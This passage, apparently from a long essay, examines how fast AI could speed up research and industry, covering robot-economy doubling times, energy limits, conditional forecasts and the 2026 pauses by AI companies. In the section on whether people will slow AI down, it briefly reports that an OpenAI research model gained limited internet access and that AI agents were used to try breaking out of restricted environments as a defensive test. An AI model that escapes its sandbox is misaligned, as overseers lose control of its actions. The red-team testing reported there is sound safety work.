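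| 0.9 | 512 times | 133 | 117 |

A full century of progress therefore needs a σ of about 0.88 or 0.89. That differs from the σ needed for half a century by less than 0.1, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in existing estimates. Whitfill and Wu's two main estimates of σ for AI companies were 2.58 and roughly zero, and they cover computing experiments, not telescopes or clinical trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a σ of 1 without estimating it.

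The result also depends on the weight given to thinking. If that weight is 70%, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, a σ of 0.8 gives a cap of about 123 times, and the decade contains 98 years of progress with λ at 1 or 83 with λ at 0.75. But their 70% includes everyone paid from research budgets, and some of those people work with their hands, so the weight on thinking alone should be lower until robots can do that work.

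The assumption that nobody builds new laboratories for ten years is also pessimistic. With equal weights and a σ of 0.8, the decade could still contain a century of progress if physical inputs to research grew by about 40% a year, or 55% with λ at 0.75. By the end of the decade, laboratory capacity would be about 30 times as large in the first case and 80 times in the second. So if thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, the century claim depends on rapid growth in physical industry, or at least in the part that serves research.

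### One technology at a time

A single σ for all research cannot tell us when any particular technology would arrive. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes that researchers study important technologies one by one:

1. Choose a technology and define it precisely, such as a probe that can land in another star system, build copies of itself and send them onwards.
2. Specify what the AI can do, for example how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machines they control.
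3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Epoch AI argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely about how difficult particular inventions are. Economic growth is a poor guide to that difficulty. Even if we knew that AI had made the world economy a hundred times larger, we would not know whether anyone could upload a human brain or build machines out of individual molecules.

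As evidence that such studies can work, Epoch AI points to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples. The examples are also better evidence that calculation can show what is possible than that it can show how long the work will take. Tsiolkovsky's calculation did not show that the engineering would take another 41 years, and AI would have to shorten that stage.

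Epoch AI argues that it is useful to study what a billion AI systems could do if they only matched the best human experts, despite another objection, that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If those systems could build a technology within a few years, smarter ones presumably could too. Otherwise, the study would at least identify which further abilities or resources matter. For a new drug, it might show whether the slow step is finding the right molecule, which AI could speed up enormously, or following patients for five years, which would take just as long with AI.

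Epoch AI knows of only one public study that combines a detailed design with assumptions about advanced AI. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build, and found that its capacity could double within weeks. His study covers building technology that engineers already understand, so it is little help in estimating how long AI would need to invent something new.

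## How fast an automated industry could double

Factories can make more of something that engineers already understand without new discoveries, so industry could grow quickly even if slow experiments held back research. The main limit on industrial growth today is the number of workers. If a country doubled its machine tools, trucks and factory buildings next year, it wouldn't have enough people to run them. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in AI Frontiers that this is why people invest so little of what they produce. They consume about four fifths of it, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

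Robots that could do all the work of making robots, machines and power plants would remove this limit, because the workforce would grow along with the equipment. Twice as many robots with twice as many mines, factories and power plants could produce twice as much. If their owners kept using the output to build more robots and equipment, industry would grow exponentially without any new inventions. Its doubling time would depend on how long a set of machines takes to build a second set.

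Some tasks might still need people. Binder replies that if people had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen could move to the remaining one. That allows a little over four doublings, if people can and will switch. Growth would then stall unless robots had learned the last tasks by then, as Binder expects they will.

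Before capable robots exist, AI could make human workers more productive. Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI directs manual workers through phones with cameras and microphones. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. More productive workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers switching to manual jobs would double it again. The tripling looks high, because in the US data used in Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a plant near the top of its industry gets only about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder estimates that better management and similar changes could close only about a third of such gaps. Whatever its size, this gain would happen once, and further growth would need robots.

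### Two quick estimates

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots and other machines could multiply once AI can control them as well as people control their own bodies. They assume physical technology stays as it is today.

The paper begins by comparing what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. If a $1 billion factory makes $1 billion of new equipment a year, it can pay for a copy of itself in a year. US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. The paper gives both figures in billions rather than trillions, which doesn't affect the ratio but must be a slip, since Binder puts the equipment and buildings of US private industry at about $27 trillion.

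They then adjust the two-year estimate. It could be too short, because complex factories often take more than a year to build and wages make up roughly half the cost of producing new equipment. But they expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh the labour costs, and think very capable AI managers might cut the doubling time by a further factor of two to four. This brings their estimate to about a year or less, with most of the reduction coming from the guess about AI managers. The ratio also covers manufacturers of food, clothes and medicines, whose equipment can't make more factories.

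Their other method asks how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself:

1. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year.
2. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with good AI control, produce twice as much per hour. Its work would be worth about $240,000 a year.
3. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar call this too simple, because a robot's price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. A company can normally spread that cost over about ten years, but if the number of robots doubles every year, new factories have to pay for themselves about ten times as fast. Doubling in five months would also mean building factories in weeks, when they now take one or two years. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years to account for these problems, then halve it because AI would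 replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price. They settle on a doubling time of about a year in the main text of their paper, but the appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades."

A robot's payback time is a poor guide to how fast industry as a whole can grow. Binder assumes a robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker, so it pays for itself in six weeks. But he finds that the economy takes about a year to double, because robots are only a small part of the equipment it needs. The payback calculation also uses today's wages, which would probably fall once robots could do the same work.

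### Tracing every input

Binder's own method covers the whole supply chain. Steel mills need ore, electricity and machinery, and the factories that make the machinery need steel. Binder matches 398 of the 402 industries in the US government's tables of purchases between industries to data on how much equipment each uses and how quickly that equipment wears out. He then applies a growth model by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything.

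With a single industry, the calculation is simple:

Growth rate = (1 − inputs used up − equipment worn out) ÷ equipment needed

Suppose that an industry needs a dollar's worth of equipment to produce a dollar of output a year, and that this production uses up 40 cents of materials and wears out 10 cents of equipment. If the remaining 50 cents goes into new equipment, the stock of equipment grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and doubles in about 17 months.

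With many industries, the equation becomes:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's output and g is the growth rate. Tables A, D and B record the materials, replacement equipment and total equipment that each industry needs from every other. The solution gives the highest growth rate at which the industries can supply all of one another's needs, and the mix of industries that achieves it. In that mix, machinery rises from about 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%.

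Binder reports growth rates, which the table below converts to doubling times. Each row adds to the conditions in the rows above it.

| Conditions | Today's operating hours | Round-the-clock shifts | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Ore and fuel become more expensive | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
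| Construction and delivery take time | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume roughly half the output | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns. He gets similar results for other rich countries.

Delays matter less than one might expect. The table assumes that buildings start producing six months, on average, after the money for them is spent, and equipment after one month. A factory that takes a year to build has an average delay of only about six months because builders use the materials gradually over the year. Raising the average delay for buildings to two years would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about 17, if equipment arrived immediately and nothing else changed.

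**Consumption** matters more. If people reinvested only half of what the economy produced, output and consumption would both double about every 20 months, according to Binder's article for AI Frontiers. Half is far more than the roughly 18% of GDP that America invests now. Binder argues that companies and countries would invest heavily because rivals that did so would soon outgrow those that didn't.

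Fuel limits how long the fastest growth could last. Building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust the world's oil reserves. Coal and gas could last much longer, but burning them on this scale would severely damage the climate. Binder estimates that an all-electric economy with round-the-clock shifts would double in about 18 months using solar power, or 17 using nuclear power. Construction delays and consumption, which these estimates leave out, would make doubling take longer. The solar estimate also assumes only four hours of battery storage, which he agrees isn't enough. He puts the doubling time without fossil fuels closer to two years than one.

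The cost of robots and computers also matters more than the article claims when it says that even a tenfold increase would not change the growth rate significantly. In Binder's technical tables, with round-the-clock shifts, making both ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to about 18. Growth would still be extremely fast by today's standards.

A commenter on the series suspects that chips would delay everything else, because manufacturers can't quickly expand such a complex industry however much they spend. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but says he hasn't studied this in detail and that a larger category might hide the problem. This is a real possibility, because his figures for how much equipment his 398 industries need come from only about 70 broader groups.

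According to the forum post sharing Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. His calculation assumes AI can already do all human work at a reasonable cost, so it isn't evidence that AI will reach that point.

### Why the first doubling would take years

These doubling times apply to an economy that already consists mostly of machinery, metals and construction. Today's economy makes mainly consumer goods and services, and has few robots or machines for making robots. In another part of the series, Binder calculates how quickly today's economy could make this shift while consumption stayed at its present level.

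Output of machinery and metals could double within months, because only a small part of today's economy produces them. Energy output would double much more slowly, because energy is already a large industry and power plants are expensive. Binder treats energy output as the best single measure of the whole economy's size.

| Energy output compared with today | Today's operating hours | Round-the-clock shifts |
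|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These figures leave out construction delays. With round-the-clock shifts, an average delay of six months, and half of output invested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3.

Converting existing buildings and machines would save a few months at most, because people still use most of them and houses are poorly suited to factory work. Investing more than about 70% of output wouldn't help much either, because the industries that make machinery can expand only at a limited rate. In the short run, investors would outbid other buyers for machines and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise.

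Binder's calculation assumes a planner who always makes the best investment for long-term growth. Real companies would make mistakes and compete for the same supplies, so his results are closer to the fastest possible transition than to a forecast. But the initial investment could be small. In a simpler version of his model, investors who put 13% of GDP into automated industry would double the economy in about five years. With 0.1% of GDP, doubling would take about twelve years, because the automated part would spend most of that time growing from its own output.

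### What robot makers could build

Epoch AI looks at how quickly manufacturers could expand in those same early years. The three-year average doubling time for robot production covers very different machines.

| Type of robot | Number made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
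| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

Humanoid robots have the fastest growth but start from the lowest base. Most buyers want them for research or marketing, so Epoch doesn't consider their six-month doubling time a reliable trend.

To estimate what would happen if robots suddenly became very useful, Epoch looked at past surges in demand. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War surge and 2.8-fold a year during it. A comparable boost would make production of drones, wheeled robots and robotic arms double every 10 to 16 months.

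Epoch expects that a robot factory with unlimited funding would take six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries, although American companies could convert car plants in six to ten months. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about as much factory space as 20 of Tesla's Texas plants.

The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slower, stronger movement. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. If every suitable reducer went into humanoids, current production would support about 500,000 robots a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 total. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Epoch thinks a surge in demand could raise production 10- to 30-fold. Three years after such a surge began, manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

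Binder's model has about 20 million robots in use after four years if factories run around the clock, and he considers his study and Epoch's broadly comparable. However, he compares his result with the 5 to 15 million humanoids a year that the supply of reducers might allow, which is higher than Epoch's overall estimate. Epoch also assumes that people run the expansion and mostly leaves out robots that build other robots. Its study is therefore a useful check on the first few years, but it can't show how fast an established robot economy would double.

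### From a year to a week

The weekly doubling that Davidson and MacAskill discuss is about 52 times as fast as yearly doubling. Better use of known methods would provide only a small part of that speed-up. For example, an automated factory wouldn't need offices or a payroll department, and it could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, a machine that lasts thirty years is a negligible part of industry for most of its life, so there is little reason to pay for that durability.

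Some old production methods would also be useful again. Since 1947, American manufacturers have replaced workers with expensive machines, which saves labour but means the equipment takes longer to reproduce. With cheap robot workers, a 1947-style steel mill might be the better choice. Binder combines changes like this and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. He doubts that existing or past methods could make it much shorter.

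Going further requires machines that are much easier to make. Davidson and Hadshar base this step on *learning curves*, which describe how costs fall as manufacturers make more of a product. If a robot takes half as much labour, material and equipment to build, the same robots can make twice as many new ones, so their doubling time halves. Across the whole economy, production has had to double about three times for costs to halve. Hardware has taken 1 to 2.5 doublings, and some chemicals, energy technologies and farm products have taken as many as ten. Davidson and Hadshar think one to five doublings is likely for robots.

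The table shows what this would mean if the first doubling took a year.

| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Doublings before it falls below a week | Growth in the number of robots | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 64 times | 2 years |
| 3 | 18 | about 260,000 times | 5.9 years |
| 5 | 30 | about a billion times | 9.8 years |
| 10 | 60 | about a billion billion times | 19.7 years |

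In the middle case, the first three doublings take three years and the last three take about five weeks. Weekly doubling could therefore begin within a decade of full automation, but only after industry had grown enormously at slower rates.

To check whether the Earth has room for that expansion, Davidson and Hadshar suppose that 5% of the sunlight reaching it powers humanoid robots that each use 100 watts, about as much as a human body. That would power 100 trillion robots, more than 10,000 per person. Companies have made fewer than 100,000 humanoids so far, so the number could grow about a billionfold. Extending the learning curves that far gives doubling times of a few days in their slowest case, a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the fastest. No factory could build a robot in under a second, so at least the fastest curve must break down long before that point.

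Relying on learning curves has two problems. First, the total number of robots ever made can double many times only because there are so few robots today. Manufacturers have already made steel mills, power stations and machine tools in huge numbers, so the total number ever made can double far fewer times. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that other equipment with a slower learning curve could hold robots back. Second, research was improving technology while production grew, so we can't tell how much of the past fall in costs came from production itself.

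The other problem is that cheaper machines still take time to build and install. Binder gives a simple equation for this:

Growth rate = a × e^(−growth rate × delay)

Here a is the growth rate without any delay. The table gives the equation's solutions for an industry that would otherwise double in a year and one that would otherwise double in a week.

| Delay before new equipment starts working | If it would otherwise double in a year | If it would otherwise double in a week |
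|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 12.2 months | 11 days |
| 1 month | 12.7 months | 20 days |
| 3 months | 13.9 months | 38 days |

A three-month delay in installing machines hardly affects yearly doubling, but it makes weekly doubling impossible. To double every week, industry would need to install machines within days and make them at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

### Small machines and animals

Smaller machines could speed up both production and installation. An engineer who commented on Binder's series argues that most industrial processes run five times as fast if everything is five times smaller. By his rough calculation, a miniature economy could double in about five weeks and then build full-sized equipment when people needed it. He notes exceptions, including ovens and electric motors. Any process with a fixed waiting time would also be an exception.

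Davidson and Hadshar expect this trend towards smaller machines to end in nanotechnology, tiny machines that can build a very wide range of structures. They use organisms to judge how fast such machines might reproduce. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to rebuild an industrial economy. Fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days under ideal conditions. Rats, a more cautious comparison, take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore suggest days or weeks as an upper bound on how fast robots could eventually multiply.

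The comparison shows that complex things which move and respond to their surroundings can reproduce this quickly, but not that machines able to make steel, chips and power stations could do the same. Fruit flies and rats also eat food in which plants have already stored energy, whereas an industry has to build its own power supply. The fruit fly's doubling time isn't a physical limit either, so the bound is an informed guess that could be too fast or too slow.

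### How fast a power supply can copy itself

In the fourth part of his series, Binder estimates how much energy alone limits the speed of growth. An energy system can't grow faster than it produces the energy needed to build more of itself. If a solar panel takes ten days to generate the energy used to make it, the number of panels can't double in less than about seven days, even if nothing else limits growth. Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, mainly because manufacturers design them to survive decades outdoors.

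Binder's alternative is a thin plastic sheet, similar to the film that farmers spread over soil, with solar cells inside. Robots would roll it out and staple it to the ground, and it would last about a year. With batteries and 1,000 km of power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Its doubling time would be 13 days including the energy needed to build the factories, and 16 days also including the time needed to make and install everything. Longer delivery times could stretch this to about a month. If industry needed no long power lines or storage, a doubling time of several days might be possible.

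The design depends on technology that nobody has used on a large scale. One important battery material needs to last a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. Binder also used an AI model to help design the system and size its factories.

The 16 days are a limit for one essential part of industry, and the whole economy could take much longer to double. Binder finds that with today's technology, running round the clock and without equipment for human workers, the doubling time would be about 7 months. Free energy would shorten it only to 5.5 months, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth. He thinks mining and smelting could probably keep pace with his solar design, but is less sure about robots and chips, whose supply chains are longer and harder to analyse.

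### Land, materials and heat

Covering all the world's land with Binder's solar sheets would supply about 6,000 terawatts, compared with the roughly 18 terawatts people use now. If output rose in step with energy use, this would allow a little over eight doublings. If the first doubling took a year and the doubling time halved after every three doublings, the eighth would take three months, so industry would run out of land before it could double in a week. If the doubling time instead halved after every doubling, the seventh would take less than six days. Using energy more efficiently or moving industry into space would allow more growth.

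Some materials would run short sooner. Binder's design would exhaust current reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts, and tin at about 1,000. He suggests that seawater could supply more iodine and that other designs could avoid caesium. He writes that copper would become scarce only after solar panels covered most of the land, but his own figures imply that the 1,500 million tonnes of known copper resources would be enough for about 1,700 terawatts, less than a third of the total. Aluminium could replace copper in many uses, so a copper shortage need not stop growth, but the design would have to change.

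Mining is only about 1% of output today, so higher mining costs would have little effect at first. Copper becomes much harder to obtain once miners have used up all ore that contains more than about 0.1% of the metal. Below that level, copper atoms are mostly bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting them may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Heat is another limit. Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, argue that the heat released by energy use limits the size of the world economy even if people stop emitting greenhouse gases. If people used 100 times as much energy as now, all of it from nuclear power or fuel, it would release about 3.5 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. That is close to the warming effect of doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide, and energy use would reach that level in fewer than seven doublings. Solar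 power would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway.

### Extrapolating from past growth

Robin Hanson extrapolates to an economy that doubles about every two weeks by supposing that another change would speed up growth about as much as the moves to farming and to industry did. By his estimates, those moves made the economy double about 246 and 144 times as fast. His extrapolation doesn't rely on any analysis of factories or robots.

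Two earlier transitions are very few to extrapolate from, and the figures for hunter-gatherers can't come from records of output. The result also depends on the initial doubling time. Hanson uses 6.3 years, but in Davidson's example the world economy now takes 24 years to double. From 24 years, the same increases in speed would give doubling times of five to nine weeks. The pattern also doesn't show when the next change would come or why it should be as large as the last two.

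Past acceleration might not continue. An Open Philanthropy essay on long-run growth concludes that any system that grows faster as it gets larger is inherently unstable and could collapse as easily as explode. Hanson also built an economic model of full automation in 2001. Binder lists it among the estimates that agree with his own doubling time of about a year.

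## How to read the ranges as conditional statements

Suppose a carmaker forecasts that its new factory will make a million cars a year once it opens. The forecast could be right even if the company never finishes the factory. It is a *conditional forecast*, a statement of what would happen if certain conditions held, which leaves open how likely those conditions are. Binder's estimate that an automated economy could double about every year is also conditional. He assumes that AI can already do all human work, so his estimate isn't wrong just because AI can't do that yet.

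People often read every claim about takeoff as a prediction, but many are something else.

- A **prediction** takes everything into account, including whether the conditions will hold. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made one in *Import AI 455* (2026). He thinks there is at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement.
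- A **scenario** is one detailed story about the future. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who helped write the story, gave April 2028 as their median date, even after assuming the story's date for the first superhuman coder.
- An **upper bound** is a limit that the true value shouldn't exceed. Davidson and Hadshar's suggestion that robots might eventually double in days or weeks is a rough upper bound, so it is not a reason to expect growth that fast.
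- A **probability range** should contain the true value with a stated probability. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

A claim can be of more than one kind at once. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland's range is also conditional, because it assumes a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

### What the main claims assume

| Claim | Main conditions | What it leaves out | Kind of statement |
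|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days | AI does most of the work of improving itself, improvements stay easy to find, and neither hardware nor training causes much delay | How likely this speed is | A category, with an argument that it is possible |
| Forethought: about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress in one | AI replaces every human researcher at a company, and nobody pauses to check safety | Growth in chips, and entirely new kinds of AI | Conditional forecast with a probability |
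| Kokotajlo and Lifland: about a year from superhuman coder to superintelligence | The superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 | The chance of that happening, and growth in training compute | Conditional forecast with a probability range |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse: a century of technology in a decade | AI can do almost all the thinking in research, its research effort grows quickly for ten years, and there is no collective decision to slow down | A measured estimate of how well thinking can replace experiments | Conditional forecast |
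| Binder: industry doubles in about a year | AI and robots do all human work at a reasonable cost, and their owners reinvest most of the output | Better technology, planning mistakes and competition for supplies | Close to an upper bound for today's technology |
| Davidson and Hadshar: robots double in days or weeks | Machines can reproduce as fast as small animals and still run an industrial economy | Whether anyone can build such machines | Rough upper bound |

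The omissions bias the results in both directions. Forethought's assumption of fixed chips and Binder's assumption of fixed technology make modeled growth slower than it might really be, while leaving out safety pauses and planning mistakes makes it faster.

Conditions that sound alike can also differ greatly. Clark's AI only has to be able to build its own successor, and he doesn't specify how fast or how cheaply. Forethought's AI has to replace each human researcher with 30 systems that think 30 times as fast. Someone could accept Clark's 60% and still think Forethought's starting point is years further away.

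### From a conditional forecast to a prediction

Multiplying a conditional forecast by the chance that its conditions hold turns it into a prediction. The numbers below are invented to show the method. Each step assumes that all the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do all AI research by the end of 2030 | 70% | 70% |
| Returns to research are high enough for progress to accelerate | 60% | 42% |
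| No shortage of chips, data or time stops the acceleration | 70% | 29% |
| Nobody deliberately slows it down | 70% | 21% |
| AI makes at least three years of progress within a year | 90% | 19% |

The conditional forecast in the last row is very likely to be right, and each of the other four steps is more likely than not. But the chance that all five hold is less than one in five.

That 19% is only part of the total chance of three years of progress in one year. The same result could happen without acceleration, if automation made research much faster from the start. A full prediction would add up the chances of each way it could happen.

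Published probabilities can't simply replace the invented ones. Forethought's 60% already includes simulations in which progress slows down, and its estimate of r already includes a deduction for a fixed supply of chips. Multiplying the 60% by the chance of acceleration, or by the chance that chips are not a bottleneck, would count the same doubts twice. Multiplying it by the invented chances of 70% for automation and 70% for no slowdown would give a prediction of about 29%.

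The chances of the steps also depend on one another. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard for AI. If it is easy, the chance of full automation by 2030 is 90% and the chance that progress then accelerates is 80%. If it is hard, the chances are 30% and 20%. On average, automation has a 60% chance and acceleration a 50% chance, which multiply to 30%. But the chance of both is 39%, because both are more likely if research is easy. Full automation would be evidence that research is easy, which would raise the chance of acceleration from 50% to 65%.

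Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027. They think that most obstacles that would stop AI from matching the best AI researchers in 2027 would also stop it from matching the best coders, so this assumption rules out many of the cases in which the next step, from coder to researcher, is slow. They still gave a 30% chance that this step would be a scientific problem, which would take human researchers about five years to solve. Their estimate that the step would take about four months with AI's help might not apply if the superhuman coder arrived in 2032.

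Other connections make a fast takeoff less likely. Rapid progress might alarm companies and governments into intervening. If the chance that nobody slows AI down fell from 70% to 40% once progress accelerated, the 19% in the table would fall to about 11%.

### Uncertain numbers and uncertain models

Researchers can be unsure both which numbers to put into a model and whether the model is right. A calculation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* shows how much the numbers matter. It assumes that AI does all AI research, that r stays at about its past level and that no other bottleneck appears. Averaging estimates from three fields of AI gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. At that value, each doubling of software takes 24% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast in about 17 months, when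 a year's worth of progress at the old pace takes five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 implies that twice as many researchers make progress about 2.6 times as fast, even though some of them would probably duplicate one another's work. If r stays the same but λ is 0.6, as Forethought assumes, the same calculation gives about three years instead of 17 months. Both estimates start from today's pace of research, so they would be shorter if automation gave research a large initial boost.

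Uncertainty about the model is harder to express as a range. Forethought's simulation varies its four inputs but fixes σ, which measures how well thinking can replace chips, at exactly 1 in every run. Its 60% therefore reflects uncertainty about r but not the possibility that a shortage of chips puts a ceiling on research. Suppose someone thinks the model has a 70% chance of being roughly right, and that if it is wrong, the chance of three years of progress in one year is only 20%. Their overall probability, still assuming full automation, would be 48%.

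*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* raises a more general doubt about such models. Researchers have checked them against growth of a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether they still work at the much higher rates of an intelligence explosion.

The ends of a range are unlikely outcomes, not forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range begins in June 2027, so they gave superintelligence about a 10% chance of arriving before then if their conditions held. Combining the ends of several ranges gives even less likely results. In Forethought's model, three years of progress could take about eleven days if three inputs were all at the top of their ranges. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all three fall within the top tenth of their ranges is one in a thousand.

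### Evidence that would test the conditions

**Full automation.** The most useful evidence here is about work that AI still does badly. In one test Clark describes, AI agents try to improve small language models with extra training. By April 2026, the best agents' models scored 25–28%, while the versions human researchers produced scored 51%. AI does much better on narrower problems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made the training code for a small model run 52 times as fast, while a person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Clark concludes that AI can automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but that it is unclear how much of the research it can do.

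**Acceleration.** In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. A single measurement can't show whether this speed-up is a one-time gain or grows with each new model, so METR would have to repeat it with later models.

**Bottlenecks.** Companies could test how often results from small experiments hold in large training runs, to find out how far a fixed stock of chips would limit research. Data could also limit progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites an estimate that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. AI can make its own training data where it can check the results quickly, as in mathematics and programming, but nobody knows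 how widely this will work.

None of this would test the physical conditions behind the other claims. Testing the claim of a century of progress in a decade would require measuring how much sooner AI-run laboratories finish whole projects, including the time spent waiting. For the claim that industry could double every year, we would need to measure how long robots take to build a working factory and how much human help they need.

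### Whether people will slow AI down

Events in 2026 began to test the assumption that nobody will deliberately slow AI down.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to back international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down but did not call for doing so immediately. They also warned that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested starting with American rules. It argued that these would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from or steal.

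On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models that month, after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. To test its new defences, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training less than a month later, on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

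At the end of November, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. Global News reports that Anthropic has taken three steps:

- It moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't ready.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models.
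- It will wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Starting training later postpones a takeoff but doesn't slow it once it begins. Withholding a model from the public may not slow a takeoff, since the company can still use the model for research. A waiting period between models slows the feedback loop, and matters more as the loop gets faster.

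In an earlier example, eleven training runs, each half as long as the one before, raised effective compute about a thousandfold in 180 days. The table adds a waiting period after each of the first ten runs.

| Wait between runs | Time for all eleven runs |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| 14 days | 10.5 months |
| 60 days | 2.1 years |
| 90 days | 3 years |

A fourteen-day wait adds about 16% to a three-month training run, but it would become the longest part of the cycle once training took less than two weeks. A company that kept to the rule could have a takeoff in days only if a single model improved enormously without a successor. The calculation assumes that each new model is needed to find the next improvement. But the company could keep using older models during the wait, so the delay would probably be shorter than in the table.

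It is hard to know how strictly Anthropic will apply these measures. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company can check the original training date or see when training starts. The 14-day rule also exempts safety and security work, and Anthropic decides which research counts. The blog accepts that the company probably delayed something, because it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in an October legal filing. But Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November.

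Competition makes a long pause harder. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself, even if it also spreads better safety practices.

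ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If so, an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies. But no American slowdown has lasted long enough to test this estimate.

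The pauses of 2026 are good evidence that a company might interrupt an intelligence explosion that would otherwise take months, especially if its models behaved dangerously. They are much weaker evidence against a century of progress in a decade. Six weeks is more than a tenth of a year but only about 1% of a decade, and preventing that much progress would take a slowdown lasting years across most of the industry.

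### What AI researchers believe

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, conducted in August and September 2025. The interviewers asked how AI might speed up its own development, and whether it could produce research that made it a better researcher. They then asked, "Some thinkers expect an intelligence explosion. Do you expect this dynamic?" Participants could also explain which parts they doubted.

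Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But in 16 interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. These answers are compatible, since someone can take a possibility seriously without expecting it to happen.

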